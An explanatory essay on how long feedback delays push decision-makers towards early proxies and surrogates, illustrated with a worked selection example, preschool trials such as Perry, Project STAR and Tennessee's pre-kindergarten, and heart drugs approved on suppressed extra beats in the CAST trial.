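# Long Feedback Delays and the Measurement of Long-Run Outcomes

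## What a feedback delay is and why it favours early measurements

A feedback delay is the time between an action and when someone can observe its outcome. It can be very short. A chatbot user can rate a reply within seconds, and the company can gather thousands of such ratings in a day and adjust the system to earn better ones. A primary school that changes how it teaches reading gets test scores at the end of the year. But the school teaches reading for what the children will be able to do as adults, and it can't observe that for two decades or more, when many of the teachers who made the change will have retired.

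The chatbot's ratings have a gap too, because a rating records whether the reply pleased the reader, while the value of an answer about a pension or a medical symptom may not show for years. A *long-run outcome* is the result that matters in the end, when it can be observed only years or generations after the action. Few decisions can wait for it, so people use a *proxy*, which is any measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A *surrogate* is an early proxy used in place of a later outcome to judge whether something works, such as the year-end reading test a ministry uses to compare two ways of teaching. Some proxies have nothing to do with time. For example, a hospital that cannot trace patients who have gone home may count only the deaths on its own wards, and this proxy is weak because it misses deaths elsewhere.

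A *feedback cycle* is one round of acting, observing the result and revising the next action. The *horizon* is how far ahead results still count in a decision or in the training of an AI system. A head teacher whose contract comes up for renewal every three years has a professional horizon of about three years, however much she cares about how the children do later in life.

### Delay, noise, rarity and unmeasurability

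Other things besides delay make it hard to learn from results, and they often occur together with it. One is noise, the random variation that hides the effect of an action. Share trading has plenty of noise but hardly any delay, since a trader can watch the price move within minutes of a purchase. Even so, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, class predicting individual share prices among the tasks in which nobody develops real skill, because the price already reflects whatever useful information the public has. A forester who plants oaks on two different soils faces little noise but a long delay, because the difference in growth will be easy to measure only after eighty years.

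Rare outcomes can be hard to learn from even when they follow their causes at once. Levinthal and March (1993) give the example of nuclear safety in *The Myopia of Learning*. Major accidents almost never happen, so safety engineers experience almost nothing but uneventful days and probably become overconfident. Researchers who hope for a major discovery probably become too pessimistic for the same reason. Other outcomes are impossible to measure, however long one waits. Whether a school gave a child a love of books is partly an outcome of this kind.

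These problems need different remedies. More observations reduce noise, and pooling records from many plants helps with rare accidents, but neither shortens the wait for a delayed result.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports an experiment that varied delay and noise separately among 249 online participants. Each participant ran a simulated service firm through four practice rounds of 24 quarters, setting pay and the organisation of work. A strategy of cheap, simple labour raised profits quickly, while a strategy of skilled, well-paid staff cost money at first but ended up 50% more profitable. Long delays moved people towards cheap labour. Impatience is not an obvious explanation, because the researchers had offered rewards for finding the strategy with the best long-term performance. When delays were short, noise also lowered the performance of the strategies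 people settled on, by a little less than half as much as delay did, but it made almost no further difference when delays were long. Participants differed widely, and delay, noise and personal background together accounted for 7% or less of the variation. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) found the same drift towards quick returns among experienced managers.

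### Four ways in which delay favours early results

The plainest is arithmetic. In twenty years a weekly cycle allows 1,040 rounds of trial and correction, and a twenty-year cycle allows one.

People also give later results less weight when they make decisions. Economists usually apply a discount rate. At 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in twenty years counts for about 38% of the same benefit today. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, similarly uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step into the future. Some discounting is sensible, because a distant result may never arrive and, as Levinthal and March concede, an organisation has to survive the short run to reach the long run. Rapid turnover is a less defensible reason. Levinthal and March add that decision-makers who change posts quickly are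 likely to discount uncertain and distant returns heavily, and most of those returns will go to their successors.

Other events between an action and a distant result also affect that result. A child taught to read by a new method may later change schools, fall ill, or look for work during a recession, all of which can affect her earnings at thirty. Researchers call the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result *credit assignment*. A randomised trial solves much of this problem, because the comparison group lives through the same twenty years. But the intervening events still add variation to earnings, so the trial needs more children to detect the same effect. Most decisions also have no comparison group.

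People who keep acting while they wait for a result add more possible causes of it. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that learn by trial and error which actions work best. The difficulty of learning grew exponentially with the delay, because the learner has to allow for every combination of earlier actions whose effects have yet to appear. With two possible actions per period and a delay of ten periods, there are 1,024 such combinations. In a curve fitted to the simulations, each added period of delay multiplied the time needed to settle on a strategy by about 2.6. That figure comes from one model, and a manager who understands the business does not have to learn by blind trial. But the simulated organisations also tended to abandon slow strategies partway through because they undervalued the intermediate steps, and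 real organisations may well do the same.

In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman examined how badly delays can impair learning even in an easy task. They modelled a plant manager who divides staff time among three activities that affect output after different delays. The task had a single best answer that never changed, and all four learning procedures they tried found it when results were immediate. With delays, the manager could settle on a poor division of time and come to believe that nothing better was possible. This could happen even with a more sophisticated procedure that fitted regressions to all the past data and was given the correct form of the equation in advance.

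Delayed feedback is even harder to interpret when several learners adjust at the same time, because each learner's results also depend on the changes the others are making. Levinthal and March describe this inside firms. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) proved something similar for algorithms that learn to play games against one another. They showed that a delay of a single step worsens both the players' joint results and their convergence on stable play under a standard method in which each player predicts its next reward from past ones. Their proposed remedy gives the prediction more weight.

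A result may arrive too late for the decision it could have informed. If the results of a 2006 reading course arrive in 2026, the school will have different staff and pupils, and probably tablets instead of workbooks. The publisher may have withdrawn the course. The results can be sound and still not help the school decide what to do next, whereas this year's test scores at least concern the course the school now uses.

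A larger sample does little to solve these problems. If a ministry enrolled a million children instead of a thousand, it would get a far more precise estimate of what one way of teaching had done, but the estimate would still take twenty years, and the ministry would have completed only one cycle of trying a method and learning the result.

### Choosing by a proxy: a worked example

Suppose that a school authority has ten candidate reading courses, and that their true long-run benefits follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure benefit in standard deviations from the average course. If the authority could see the true benefit of each course and pick the best, its expected gain over a random pick would be the expected value of the largest of *n* draws:

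n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of the distribution below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula, of which this is the top-ranked case. For ten draws, a University of Washington table gives 1.53875, so one round of selection on the true outcome gains about 1.54 standard deviations. Each round takes twenty years.

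Suppose the authority instead chooses by a test at the end of a one-week trial, and the test score has a correlation of 0.3 with the long-run benefit. The winner scores 1.54 standard deviations above the average on the test, but on average only three-tenths of that lead carries over to the long-run benefit, a gain of 0.46 standard deviations. This is less than a third of the gain from one round of choosing by the long-run benefit itself. But the authority can make ten new variants of the winner and test them the following week. If the correlation holds and the gains add up, four rounds of testing bring a gain of 1.85 standard deviations within a month, more than the single round of choosing by the long-run benefit.

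On these assumptions, *k* rounds using a proxy with correlation ρ beat one round on the true outcome whenever ρ × *k* is greater than 1, so even a weak proxy is good enough if it allows enough rounds. Four rounds need a correlation above 0.25, and a year of weekly rounds needs one of about 0.02. The authority can't easily make up for slow rounds by testing more courses at once. The best of a thousand courses, chosen on the true outcome after twenty years, would be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, while eight weekly rounds with the weak proxy would gain 3.69 standard deviations. Adding pupils to each trial makes the scores more reliable, which raises their correlation with the long-run benefit towards 0.3 but never above it.

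The result therefore depends almost entirely on the two assumptions, and the one about the correlation is riskier. A correlation between test scores and adult outcomes that holds across ordinary courses may fail among courses already selected for high scores. Suppose that the first four rounds remove courses that teach badly, which improves both test scores and adult outcomes. From the fifth round on, the remaining variants differ mainly in how much time they take from stories and conversation to drill test items, and among these variants the correlation is −0.3. Each further round then lowers the adult outcome by 0.46 standard deviations. After eight rounds the adult outcome is back where it began, and after twelve it is 1.85 standard deviations below that level.

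Test scores have meanwhile risen by 1.54 standard deviations every week, in the harmful rounds as much as in the useful ones, but the people whose lives could reveal the reversal are still six years old in this example. No real course could raise test scores by eighteen standard deviations, so the sizes are only illustrative, and whether a correlation changes sign is an empirical question in each case.

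### What people and organisations learn when results come late

The psychologist Robin Hogarth's 2001 distinction between *kind* and *wicked* learning environments fits the authority's position. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes directly to the judgements behind them. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the case of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was known for detecting typhoid fever in its first stages. He made his predictions after feeling patients' tongues, and they always came true because his hands were spreading the disease. His feedback misled him even though he did not have to wait decades for it, so a short delay does not guarantee good feedback.

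Hogarth and colleagues recast the distinction as a comparison between the setting in which a person learns and the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment remains kind, though less predictable, if the two differ only at random. Systematic differences make it wicked, and then a larger sample might not help. Their definition does not mention delay, but a long delay can produce several of the mismatches they list. Late results are missing from what the learner has seen until they arrive, much as a personnel manager never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. By the time the results arrive, the population may have changed without the learner noticing, as when a local university lowers its admission standards and the manager keeps reading applications in the old way. People can learn to allow for recurring changes, such as the seasons, but only after several complete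 cycles, and most careers are too short for that when the delay is twenty years.

Klein had studied fire commanders who size up a burning building in moments, and Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of confident judges. They nevertheless agreed that skilled intuition develops under two conditions: the environment offers regular cues, and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some nurses there recognise that an infant is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests come back positive, and the infant's condition soon shows whether they were right.

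Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts are worse placed, because they may get ample confirmation on short-term tasks while the feedback on their long-term judgements is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they earn on short-term judgements carries over to long-term ones, and people cannot tell from how sure they feel whether an intuition comes from skill. The managers whom Rahmandad and Gary tested fit this account fairly well. Delay and uncertainty could lead participants to persist with the strategy they initially believed in. The managers trusted their prior beliefs more than other participants did, and performed worse when the simulated firm did not work as those beliefs implied.

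Statistical formulas can help when cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63 and less accurate in 8, with no difference in the rest. They also say that building a formula requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. These requirements are all harder to meet when the outcome takes twenty years. Anyone who builds the formula without waiting that long has to fit it to an early measurement, so it predicts that measurement rather than the long-run outcome.

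Organisations have a similar problem, which would arise even if every member judged well. Levinthal and March call it myopia, meaning neglect of the long run, the larger system and failures. It results from successful learning. An organisation can put its effort into refining what it already does (*exploitation*) or searching for something new (*exploration*), and exploitation gives "clearer, earlier, and closer feedback". The organisation therefore gets better at its present business, which makes every alternative look less attractive, so it does still more of the same. One of their examples is Ford, which drove down the cost of the Model T and then had to shut its factory for a considerable period to change over to the Model A. Promotion adds to the effect because firms advance people whose records look good, and where results are slow, those records consist largely of early measurements.

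Feedback delays do not necessarily hurt every firm. *Time delays, competitive interdependence, and firm performance* describes simulations in which delays led rival firms to underestimate the reward from competitive moves and make too few of them. This restraint could raise the firms' performance as a group.

Delay can also lead organisations to abandon new ideas too soon. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organisation tries a new idea, gets poor results because nobody has had practice with it yet, and replaces it with another new idea that disappoints for the same reason. A school district that changes its reading course every three years because the first scores were low may be in this trap.

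## Preschool programmes whose effects appear in adulthood

The reading courses in the worked example are imaginary, but researchers have followed children from several real preschool programmes for years, in two cases into adulthood. They found *fade-out*, in which a measured early effect shrinks in the years after a programme ends. Fade-out was followed by differences in the children's adult lives in the two trials with adult results, and by worse results at school in a more recent trial.

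### The Perry Preschool experiment

In the early and mid-1960s, the Perry Preschool experiment enrolled 123 children in Ypsilanti, a town near Detroit. All were African-American, came from poor families and had low IQs at entry (the intended range was 70 to 85, against a population average of 100). From the age of three, children in the preschool group attended class for two and a half hours every weekday of the school year, and a teacher visited each family once a week. Most took part for two years. *Analyzing social experiments as implemented* (Heckman, Moon and colleagues, 2010) describes the programme and its unusually long follow-up. Researchers surveyed the preschool and control groups every year until age 15 and again at 19, 27 and 40, when they still reached more than 91% of the original children.

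The preschool group's IQ scores rose at first, but the gain faded within a few years of the programme's end. According to *Explaining Children's Life Outcomes*, observers took the lack of a lasting effect as a sign that the programme had failed.

By age 19, 84% of the women in the preschool group had graduated from high school, compared with 23% in the control group. The women from the preschool group were also more likely to have a job at 19 and 27, but by 40 the control group had caught up. Men's graduation rates hardly differed, but by age 40 men in the preschool group had on average about 7.5 adult arrests, compared with 11.7 in the control group. The evidence on earnings is weaker, at least for women. Those who had attended preschool earned about $4,600 more a year at 27 and $4,350 more at 40, in 2006 dollars, but the study included so few women that gaps of this size could easily arise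 by chance.

In *The Rate of Return to the High/Scope Perry Preschool Program* (2010), Heckman and the same co-authors estimated the programme's rate of return to society. Most of their estimates lie between 7% and 10% a year, above the historical return on shares but well below most earlier estimates for Perry, which were reported without standard errors to show their uncertainty. Savings from reduced crime are one of the larger benefits. By age 40, the crimes of the average man in the control group had cost about $776,000, including the costs of victims, police, courts and prison. The cost for the average man in the preschool group was about $351,000 lower. These totals include a money value for lives lost, so a few very serious crimes can change them substantially in a group this small.

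### Objections to Perry and the replies

Critics have objected to the experiment's small size, its many outcomes and the way the researchers formed the groups. Each group had only about 25 to 40 children of each sex. A trial of 123 children split roughly in half has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if that effect is at least about half a standard deviation. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. The data include more than 715 outcomes. Even if the programme had no effect, about 36 of them would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance, and a researcher who reported only those would make the programme seem to have many effects.

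The assignment of children to groups was only partly random. In each yearly intake, the researchers ranked the children by IQ, put odd and even ranks into separate groups, and then swapped some children to balance the groups by sex and family background. A coin toss decided which group would get preschool. Younger siblings of children already in the study went straight into the older child's group. After the toss, the researchers moved five children of working mothers from the preschool group to the control group, because working mothers had trouble with the home visits and the half-day timetable.

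Heckman and colleagues addressed the concern about sample size with permutation tests, which do not depend on large samples. They reshuffled the preschool and control labels among children from similar backgrounds and counted how often a reshuffle produced a difference as large as the real one. Because there were many outcomes, they grouped them into blocks, such as women's schooling or men's arrests, and required stronger evidence to account for the number of tests in each block. The gain in women's graduation and the fall in men's adult arrests both easily met this standard. However, the tests were one-sided, looking only for benefits, which makes it easier to reach significance.

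On the swaps, they point out that children of working mothers had higher test scores at the start. Moving such children into the control group would make preschool look less effective than it was, and when the team adjusted for mothers' work and other background measures, the evidence for the programme became stronger. But another imbalance favoured the preschool group, which included six of the seven children from families above the study's intended limit for social and economic status. Adjustment can correct only for differences recorded in the 1960s. The replies make it hard to attribute the whole result to luck, but they leave the size of the effects very uncertain.

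### Project STAR

Tennessee's Project STAR, a much larger experiment, produced a similar sequence. In the second half of the 1980s, it randomly assigned 11,571 students and their teachers to classrooms within their schools, from kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages five to nine), mainly to test small classes. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) linked the children to administrative records two decades later and found that kindergarten test scores were highly correlated with earnings at 27, college attendance, home ownership and retirement savings.

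Such a correlation could simply mean that advantaged children do well at both ages. Randomly assigning students to classes allowed a better test. Chetty and colleagues measured the quality of each child's class by the classmates' test scores at the end of the year, so quality includes anything that raised those scores, whether the teacher, the other children or the mood of the class. Students assigned to better classes later earned more and were more likely to go to college. Their advantage in test scores faded in later grades, but their gains in noncognitive measures, such as effort and behaviour, lasted. Students with a more experienced kindergarten teacher also earned more.

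Scores at the end of kindergarten predicted which classes would raise earnings, but scores several years later did not, even though they were measured closer in time to the earnings. Following the usual advice to wait a little longer for a better measurement would therefore have produced a worse proxy.

Small classes show almost the opposite pattern, with higher test scores in third grade but no significant effect on earnings at 27. *Small class sizes for improving student achievement in primary and secondary schools* collects four analyses of the STAR data, all of which found that children in small classes were ahead at the end of third grade, by 0.22 to 0.26 standard deviations in reading and 0.15 to 0.23 in mathematics. Chetty and colleagues note that the earnings estimate is imprecise, so it is compatible with a worthwhile gain as well as with none.

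### Early gains that reversed or disappeared

A later trial in Tennessee has done the most to cast doubt on the lesson people drew from Perry. The state's pre-kindergarten programme offers four-year-olds from low-income families a full school day, in classes of no more than 20 with a licensed teacher. Seventy-nine sites had more applicants than places in 2009 and 2010 and allotted the places at random. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of these applicants through sixth grade, when most children are eleven or twelve.

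At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the children who had attended were clearly ahead, especially in literacy. The gains were largest for those who had started with low scores or did not speak English as their first language. Most of the advantage had gone by the end of kindergarten. By third grade, the children offered a place scored lower in mathematics and science than those on the waiting list, and by sixth grade they were behind in English too. The gap in sixth-grade mathematics was 0.18 standard deviations. This understates the effect of attending, because a third of the waiting-list children got in anyway and some of those offered a place did not attend. Correcting for this raises the estimated loss from attending to 0.33 standard deviations.

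Other records showed a similar pattern. In sixth grade, 11.7% of the children with an offer had a special education plan, compared with 8.4% of the others, perhaps partly because an extra year in school gave staff more time to identify them. By then, 27% of the children with an offer had a disciplinary offence on record, compared with 23% of the others. Their attendance was very slightly worse, but the two groups did not differ in how many had repeated a grade.

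The early tests covered only the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to them, while the later results come from state records on nearly everyone. This difference does not seem to explain the reversal, because the tested children also show losses in sixth grade, of 0.11 standard deviations in mathematics. Poor programme quality is not an obvious explanation either, since Tennessee met nine of the ten quality standards in use when the programme began, and its immediate gains compared well with those of other states. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, which left them more freedom than is ideal, but with this many children and such consistent test results, chance alone is an unlikely cause.

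Baby's First Years, a trial of cash payments rather than preschool, found an early sign of an effect that later measurements did not confirm. To test whether money itself changes how children develop, its researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line in four US metropolitan areas in 2018 and 2019, shortly after they gave birth. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20, to spend as they liked.

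In *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity*, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2022) recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 435 of the children at about age one. Earlier studies had linked more activity at medium and high frequencies to better language and thinking later on, so this was a surrogate several steps away from anything parents would notice. Infants in the high-cash group had more of this activity, by 0.17 to 0.26 standard deviations depending on the frequency band. Two of the three differences were significant when tested individually, but none was after the preplanned adjustment for multiple tests. Some unplanned analyses did reach significance.

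The announcement made a stronger claim than the statistics supported. Its headline was *Cash Support for Low-Income Families Impacts Infant Brain Activity* (2022), and its first paragraph described a direct impact on brain development. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Natasha Pilkauskas, a public policy researcher outside the team, called the study very important but said it needed confirmation, including in older children.

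The results at age four did not provide that confirmation. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) tested seven outcomes chosen in advance, including vocabulary, self-control in a sorting game, behaviour problems and a single combined score for medium- and high-frequency brain activity. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them. Of the six outcomes with a predicted direction, only two showed differences in that direction. *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) also found no effect on its primary measure at age four.

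The age-four data also cast doubt on the surrogate. Across the children in the trial, the combined brain score did not correlate with test results or behaviour at the same age, though some individual frequency bands did. The high-cash group had somewhat more activity in one band, but the team had not specified that comparison in advance. The data can't show whether the result at age one was due to chance or was a real difference that faded.

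Noble and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lack of effects. The payments added only about 18% to the average mother's income, inflation reduced their value, and pandemic relief in 2021 made far larger sums available to both groups. Money alone may not be enough, or its effects may take more than four years to appear. Because some of Perry's effects appeared in adulthood, nobody can rule out a delay, so an early null result can't settle whether the payments help children. However, Perry's children did gain on tests at first, while the children in Baby's First Years have shown no early test gain that could have faded and returned.

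### What an evaluator would have concluded at age eight

Suppose an evaluator had to recommend keeping or closing each programme when the children were eight, based on the test results available then. Baby's First Years has no results from that age, so the table gives its results from age four.

| Programme | Early picture | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | IQ gain gone or nearly gone | More women finish high school, fewer arrests |
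| STAR, better classes | Score advantage probably shrinking | Higher earnings, more college attendance |
| STAR, small classes | Clear lead in reading and mathematics | No significant effect on earnings at 27, estimate imprecise |
| Tennessee pre-kindergarten | Early gains gone, scores slightly behind | Larger deficits and more offences by sixth grade |
| Baby's First Years | No significant effect at four | Not yet known |

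By the time the children were eight, the early gains from both Perry and Tennessee's pre-kindergarten had mostly disappeared. An evaluator using the results at that age would probably have closed both programmes, which would have been a mistake for Perry but, on the evidence through sixth grade, the right decision for Tennessee. Both programmes looked successful when they ended, so an evaluator using those earlier results would have been right to keep Perry but wrong to keep Tennessee's programme.

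Sixth grade is also an early point at which to measure outcomes. Durkin and colleagues note that children in the Abecedarian project, another small, intensive programme of Perry's generation, were more aggressive than the control group in their first school years but later did better in education and work. The Tennessee children could also benefit as adults, though there is no sign of this in their records so far.

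### Why early effects fade and later ones appear

Perhaps the most popular explanation is that the programmes changed something the tests did not measure. A child who has learned to sit through a lesson, keep trying and get on with a teacher may score no higher at eight than her classmates, but be much less likely to drop out at sixteen. According to *The educational and labor market returns to preschool attendance in Austria*, an analysis of Perry by Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev singled out children's motivation at school and disruptive behaviour such as lying, fighting and teasing. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, notes that noncognitive skills in eighth grade explained more of the earnings gains from STAR than test scores did.

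A more recent trial of a preschool programme called REDI fits this account. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* reports that the programme's gains in vocabulary and early reading faded after children started school, but the social and emotional gains lasted to the end of elementary school. The proposed explanation is that better behaviour improves a child's relations with teachers and classmates, which helps her take part in lessons.

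If this is right, an evaluator could have judged Perry correctly when the children were eight by asking their teachers about behaviour. That is one argument for a surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from several early measurements at once. But the Abecedarian children's early aggression shows that behaviour can also mislead. Durkin and colleagues cite evidence that children who develop self-control by themselves have better health and finances in their thirties, but nobody knows whether self-control produced by a programme has the same effect.

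Another explanation for fade-out is that the control group catches up, often while the children in the programme keep what they learned. A child who knows all 26 letters of the alphabet at four has no more letters to learn, so the gap closes when children who stayed at home learn them in kindergarten. Vocabulary, background knowledge and mathematical reasoning have no such ceiling, but they are harder to teach and to test, so preschools that want quick, visible gains have a reason to concentrate on letters. This is a small version of the problem in the worked example, where the courses with the highest scores had begun to drill test items.

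Catching up explains why a lead disappears, but not why adults differ later or why the Tennessee children fell behind. Durkin and colleagues speculate that the extra disciplinary offences arose because rooms of 20 four-year-olds need so much adult control that children may not develop enough self-control.

Children's surroundings after a programme ends probably matter too. Most of the Tennessee children went on to ordinary schools, and the two groups' schools did not differ in quality. Pre-kindergarten had a positive effect on third-grade scores among the 12% who later had both better schools and better teachers, but this is weaker evidence than the main comparison because families had partly chosen those schools. A Swedish study, *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, compared children adopted into better-off homes with siblings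 who were not. The adopted boys still had higher cognitive scores at 18, and the study suggests this may be because adoption changed their surroundings permanently.

Chance could explain parts of the pattern. Perry's results could have been partly luck, and the trial became famous because they were striking, while small trials from the same years with dull results got less attention. Chance cannot easily explain the STAR results, because STAR had nearly a hundred times as many children as Perry. It is most plausible as an explanation for the infant brain result, which was based on fewer than half of the children in the trial and was not statistically significant after the planned correction.

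### When the alternative to preschool changes

A trial compares a programme with whatever the control group does instead. Suppose preschool benefits a child who would otherwise stay at home by B, and a share s of the control group attends an equally good preschool elsewhere. The measured effect is then (1 − s) × B. Perry's control children had few alternatives in the early 1960s, so s was close to zero and the trial measured nearly all of B.

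Later trials have measured much less of it. Before 1980 only two US states funded pre-kindergarten, and 43 did by the time Durkin and colleagues wrote. In a study of Boston's programme that they describe, 72% of the children who lost the lottery for their first choice attended another of the city's pre-kindergartens, 24% went to other centres, and about 3% had no preschool. By the formula, that trial could detect about 3% of B. It found no difference in third-grade scores, which is useful to a parent choosing between two preschools in Boston but gives almost no information about preschool compared with staying at home.

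In Tennessee, 63% of the tested children who did not attend the programme were cared for at home, and about a third went to a private centre or to Head Start, the federal preschool programme. If these alternatives were as good as the programme, they would shrink its measured benefit by about a third but would not turn it into a loss. A negative result therefore means either that the alternatives were better than the programme, or that the programme's effect on these outcomes, compared with home care, had become negative.

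The effect of a preschool programme can change as children's homes change. In Perry's first two intakes, mothers had on average about nine years of schooling, 58% of families were on welfare and 24% had a dictionary in the house. Two and a half hours a day with a trained teacher may help children from such homes a great deal, and help those with more books and better-educated parents much less. The programmes also differ, since Perry combined short days with weekly home visits, while Tennessee's programme lasts a full school day. Heckman and colleagues conclude that Perry's children represent a disadvantaged part of the African-American population, and note that advocates nevertheless use the results to argue for preschool for everyone.

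The most direct sign that a preschool programme's effects depend on when children attended comes from Head Start. Durkin and colleagues cite a comparison of siblings born between 1976 and 1986, in which those who attended did better as adults even though their test-score advantage had faded. Other researchers found that the benefit shrank when they followed the same people for longer, and that among children born later, those who attended were less likely to be working or studying than siblings who had mostly stayed at home.

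Preschool changes slowly enough for a ten-year-old result to be of some use, whereas evidence about digital products can go out of date within a few years. But adult results take much longer than ten years. Chetty and colleagues measured earnings at age 27, and the Tennessee children will reach that age between 2031 and 2033 and turn 40 in the mid-2040s. A state that waits for results at those ages will learn how a programme it ran in 2009 and 2010 compared with the homes and childcare centres of those years.

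## Drugs approved on early signs of benefit

Researchers can usually learn within a few years whether a heart or cancer drug keeps patients alive, much sooner than they can learn how a preschool affects children as adults. Regulators can therefore check an early measurement, called a surrogate, against the outcome it stands in for while doctors are still prescribing the drug. But a trial that measures deaths needs many patients and long follow-up. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe the resources such trials require as a powerful incentive to look for smaller and shorter designs, which surrogates make possible.

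### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system as well as its muscle. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats looked dangerous because they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping and soon kills. A portable recorder can count a patient's extra beats in a day, but a doctor who waits to see whether the patient dies will learn the answer too late to help. Doctors therefore used the beats as a surrogate for sudden death and prescribed drugs that suppressed them.

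Encainide and flecainide suppressed stray heartbeats well. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains that both drugs block sodium channels, the pores through which a heart cell takes in the charge that starts each beat. With fewer channels open, a stray beat is less likely to start.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs prevented sudden death. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. By the surrogate measure, treatment had already worked for these patients. Only they entered the main comparison, in which the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

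The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average follow-up of ten months, and the table also lists the causes of death.

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
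| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients on the drugs and 3.5% among those on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, the cause of death doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

The researchers could not explain the deaths then. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes them to scars and to heart muscle that was still short of blood, at a time when few patients had procedures to restore the supply. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against flecainide for patients like those in the trial, who had survived a heart attack within the past two years. But it objects that doctors extended the warning to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

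In a much smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, nine of the 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with one of the 47 on placebo, according to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*. The trial's own report still called lorcainide an effective antiarrhythmic agent, though it noted that the study was not designed to evaluate survival. Among patients with recordings in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. Patients who had already died had no recordings that week, so the surrogate left out the people the drug may have killed.

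### Prentice's criterion for a valid surrogate

Doctors had good reason to think that having extra heartbeats was associated with sudden death, and some statisticians were willing to call any measurement a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

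Prentice turned this into two conditions. Let λ(t) be the death rate at time t among patients still alive, x the treatment a patient receives, and S the history of the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time. The conditions are:

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t)

The first means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate history, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of death. All of the treatment's effect on survival has to pass through the surrogate. The second means the surrogate carries at least some information about the risk of dying.

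A treatment group's death rate is the average of λ(t | S) over the surrogate histories of its members. Under the first condition, a treatment can change that average only by changing the histories, so a drug that affects survival must also affect the surrogate. Inferring that a drug affects survival because it affects the surrogate requires the second condition, along with the assumption that the effects of the changed histories on the death rate do not cancel out exactly.

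The first condition did not hold in CAST. If frequent extra beats mean a higher risk of death, and the drugs affected survival only through those beats, then suppressing the beats should have reduced deaths. Deaths instead more than doubled, so the drugs must have made patients more likely to die than untreated patients with the same heart recordings.

A measurement can meet the criterion for one kind of treatment and fail it for another. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may work as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the two conditions are hard to verify, and that they match Prentice's definition exactly only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures. Checking the conditions also requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate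 was meant to make unnecessary. At least some trials must therefore follow patients until deaths occur before others can rely on the surrogate.

### Why surrogates fail and how some earn trust

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified the failures of surrogates by the causal routes that connect a disease, a treatment and an outcome. Sometimes the surrogate is not on the causal route to the outcome. For example, stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but removing the stains would not prevent cancer.

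A surrogate can also mislead when a disease harms patients by several routes and the treatment acts only on the one the surrogate measures. For example, a cancer drug can shrink the main tumour, which shows on a scan, without affecting the cells that have spread and will kill the patient. The opposite mistake occurs when a treatment helps by a route the surrogate doesn't measure, as probably happened with the children's IQ scores in the Perry experiment.

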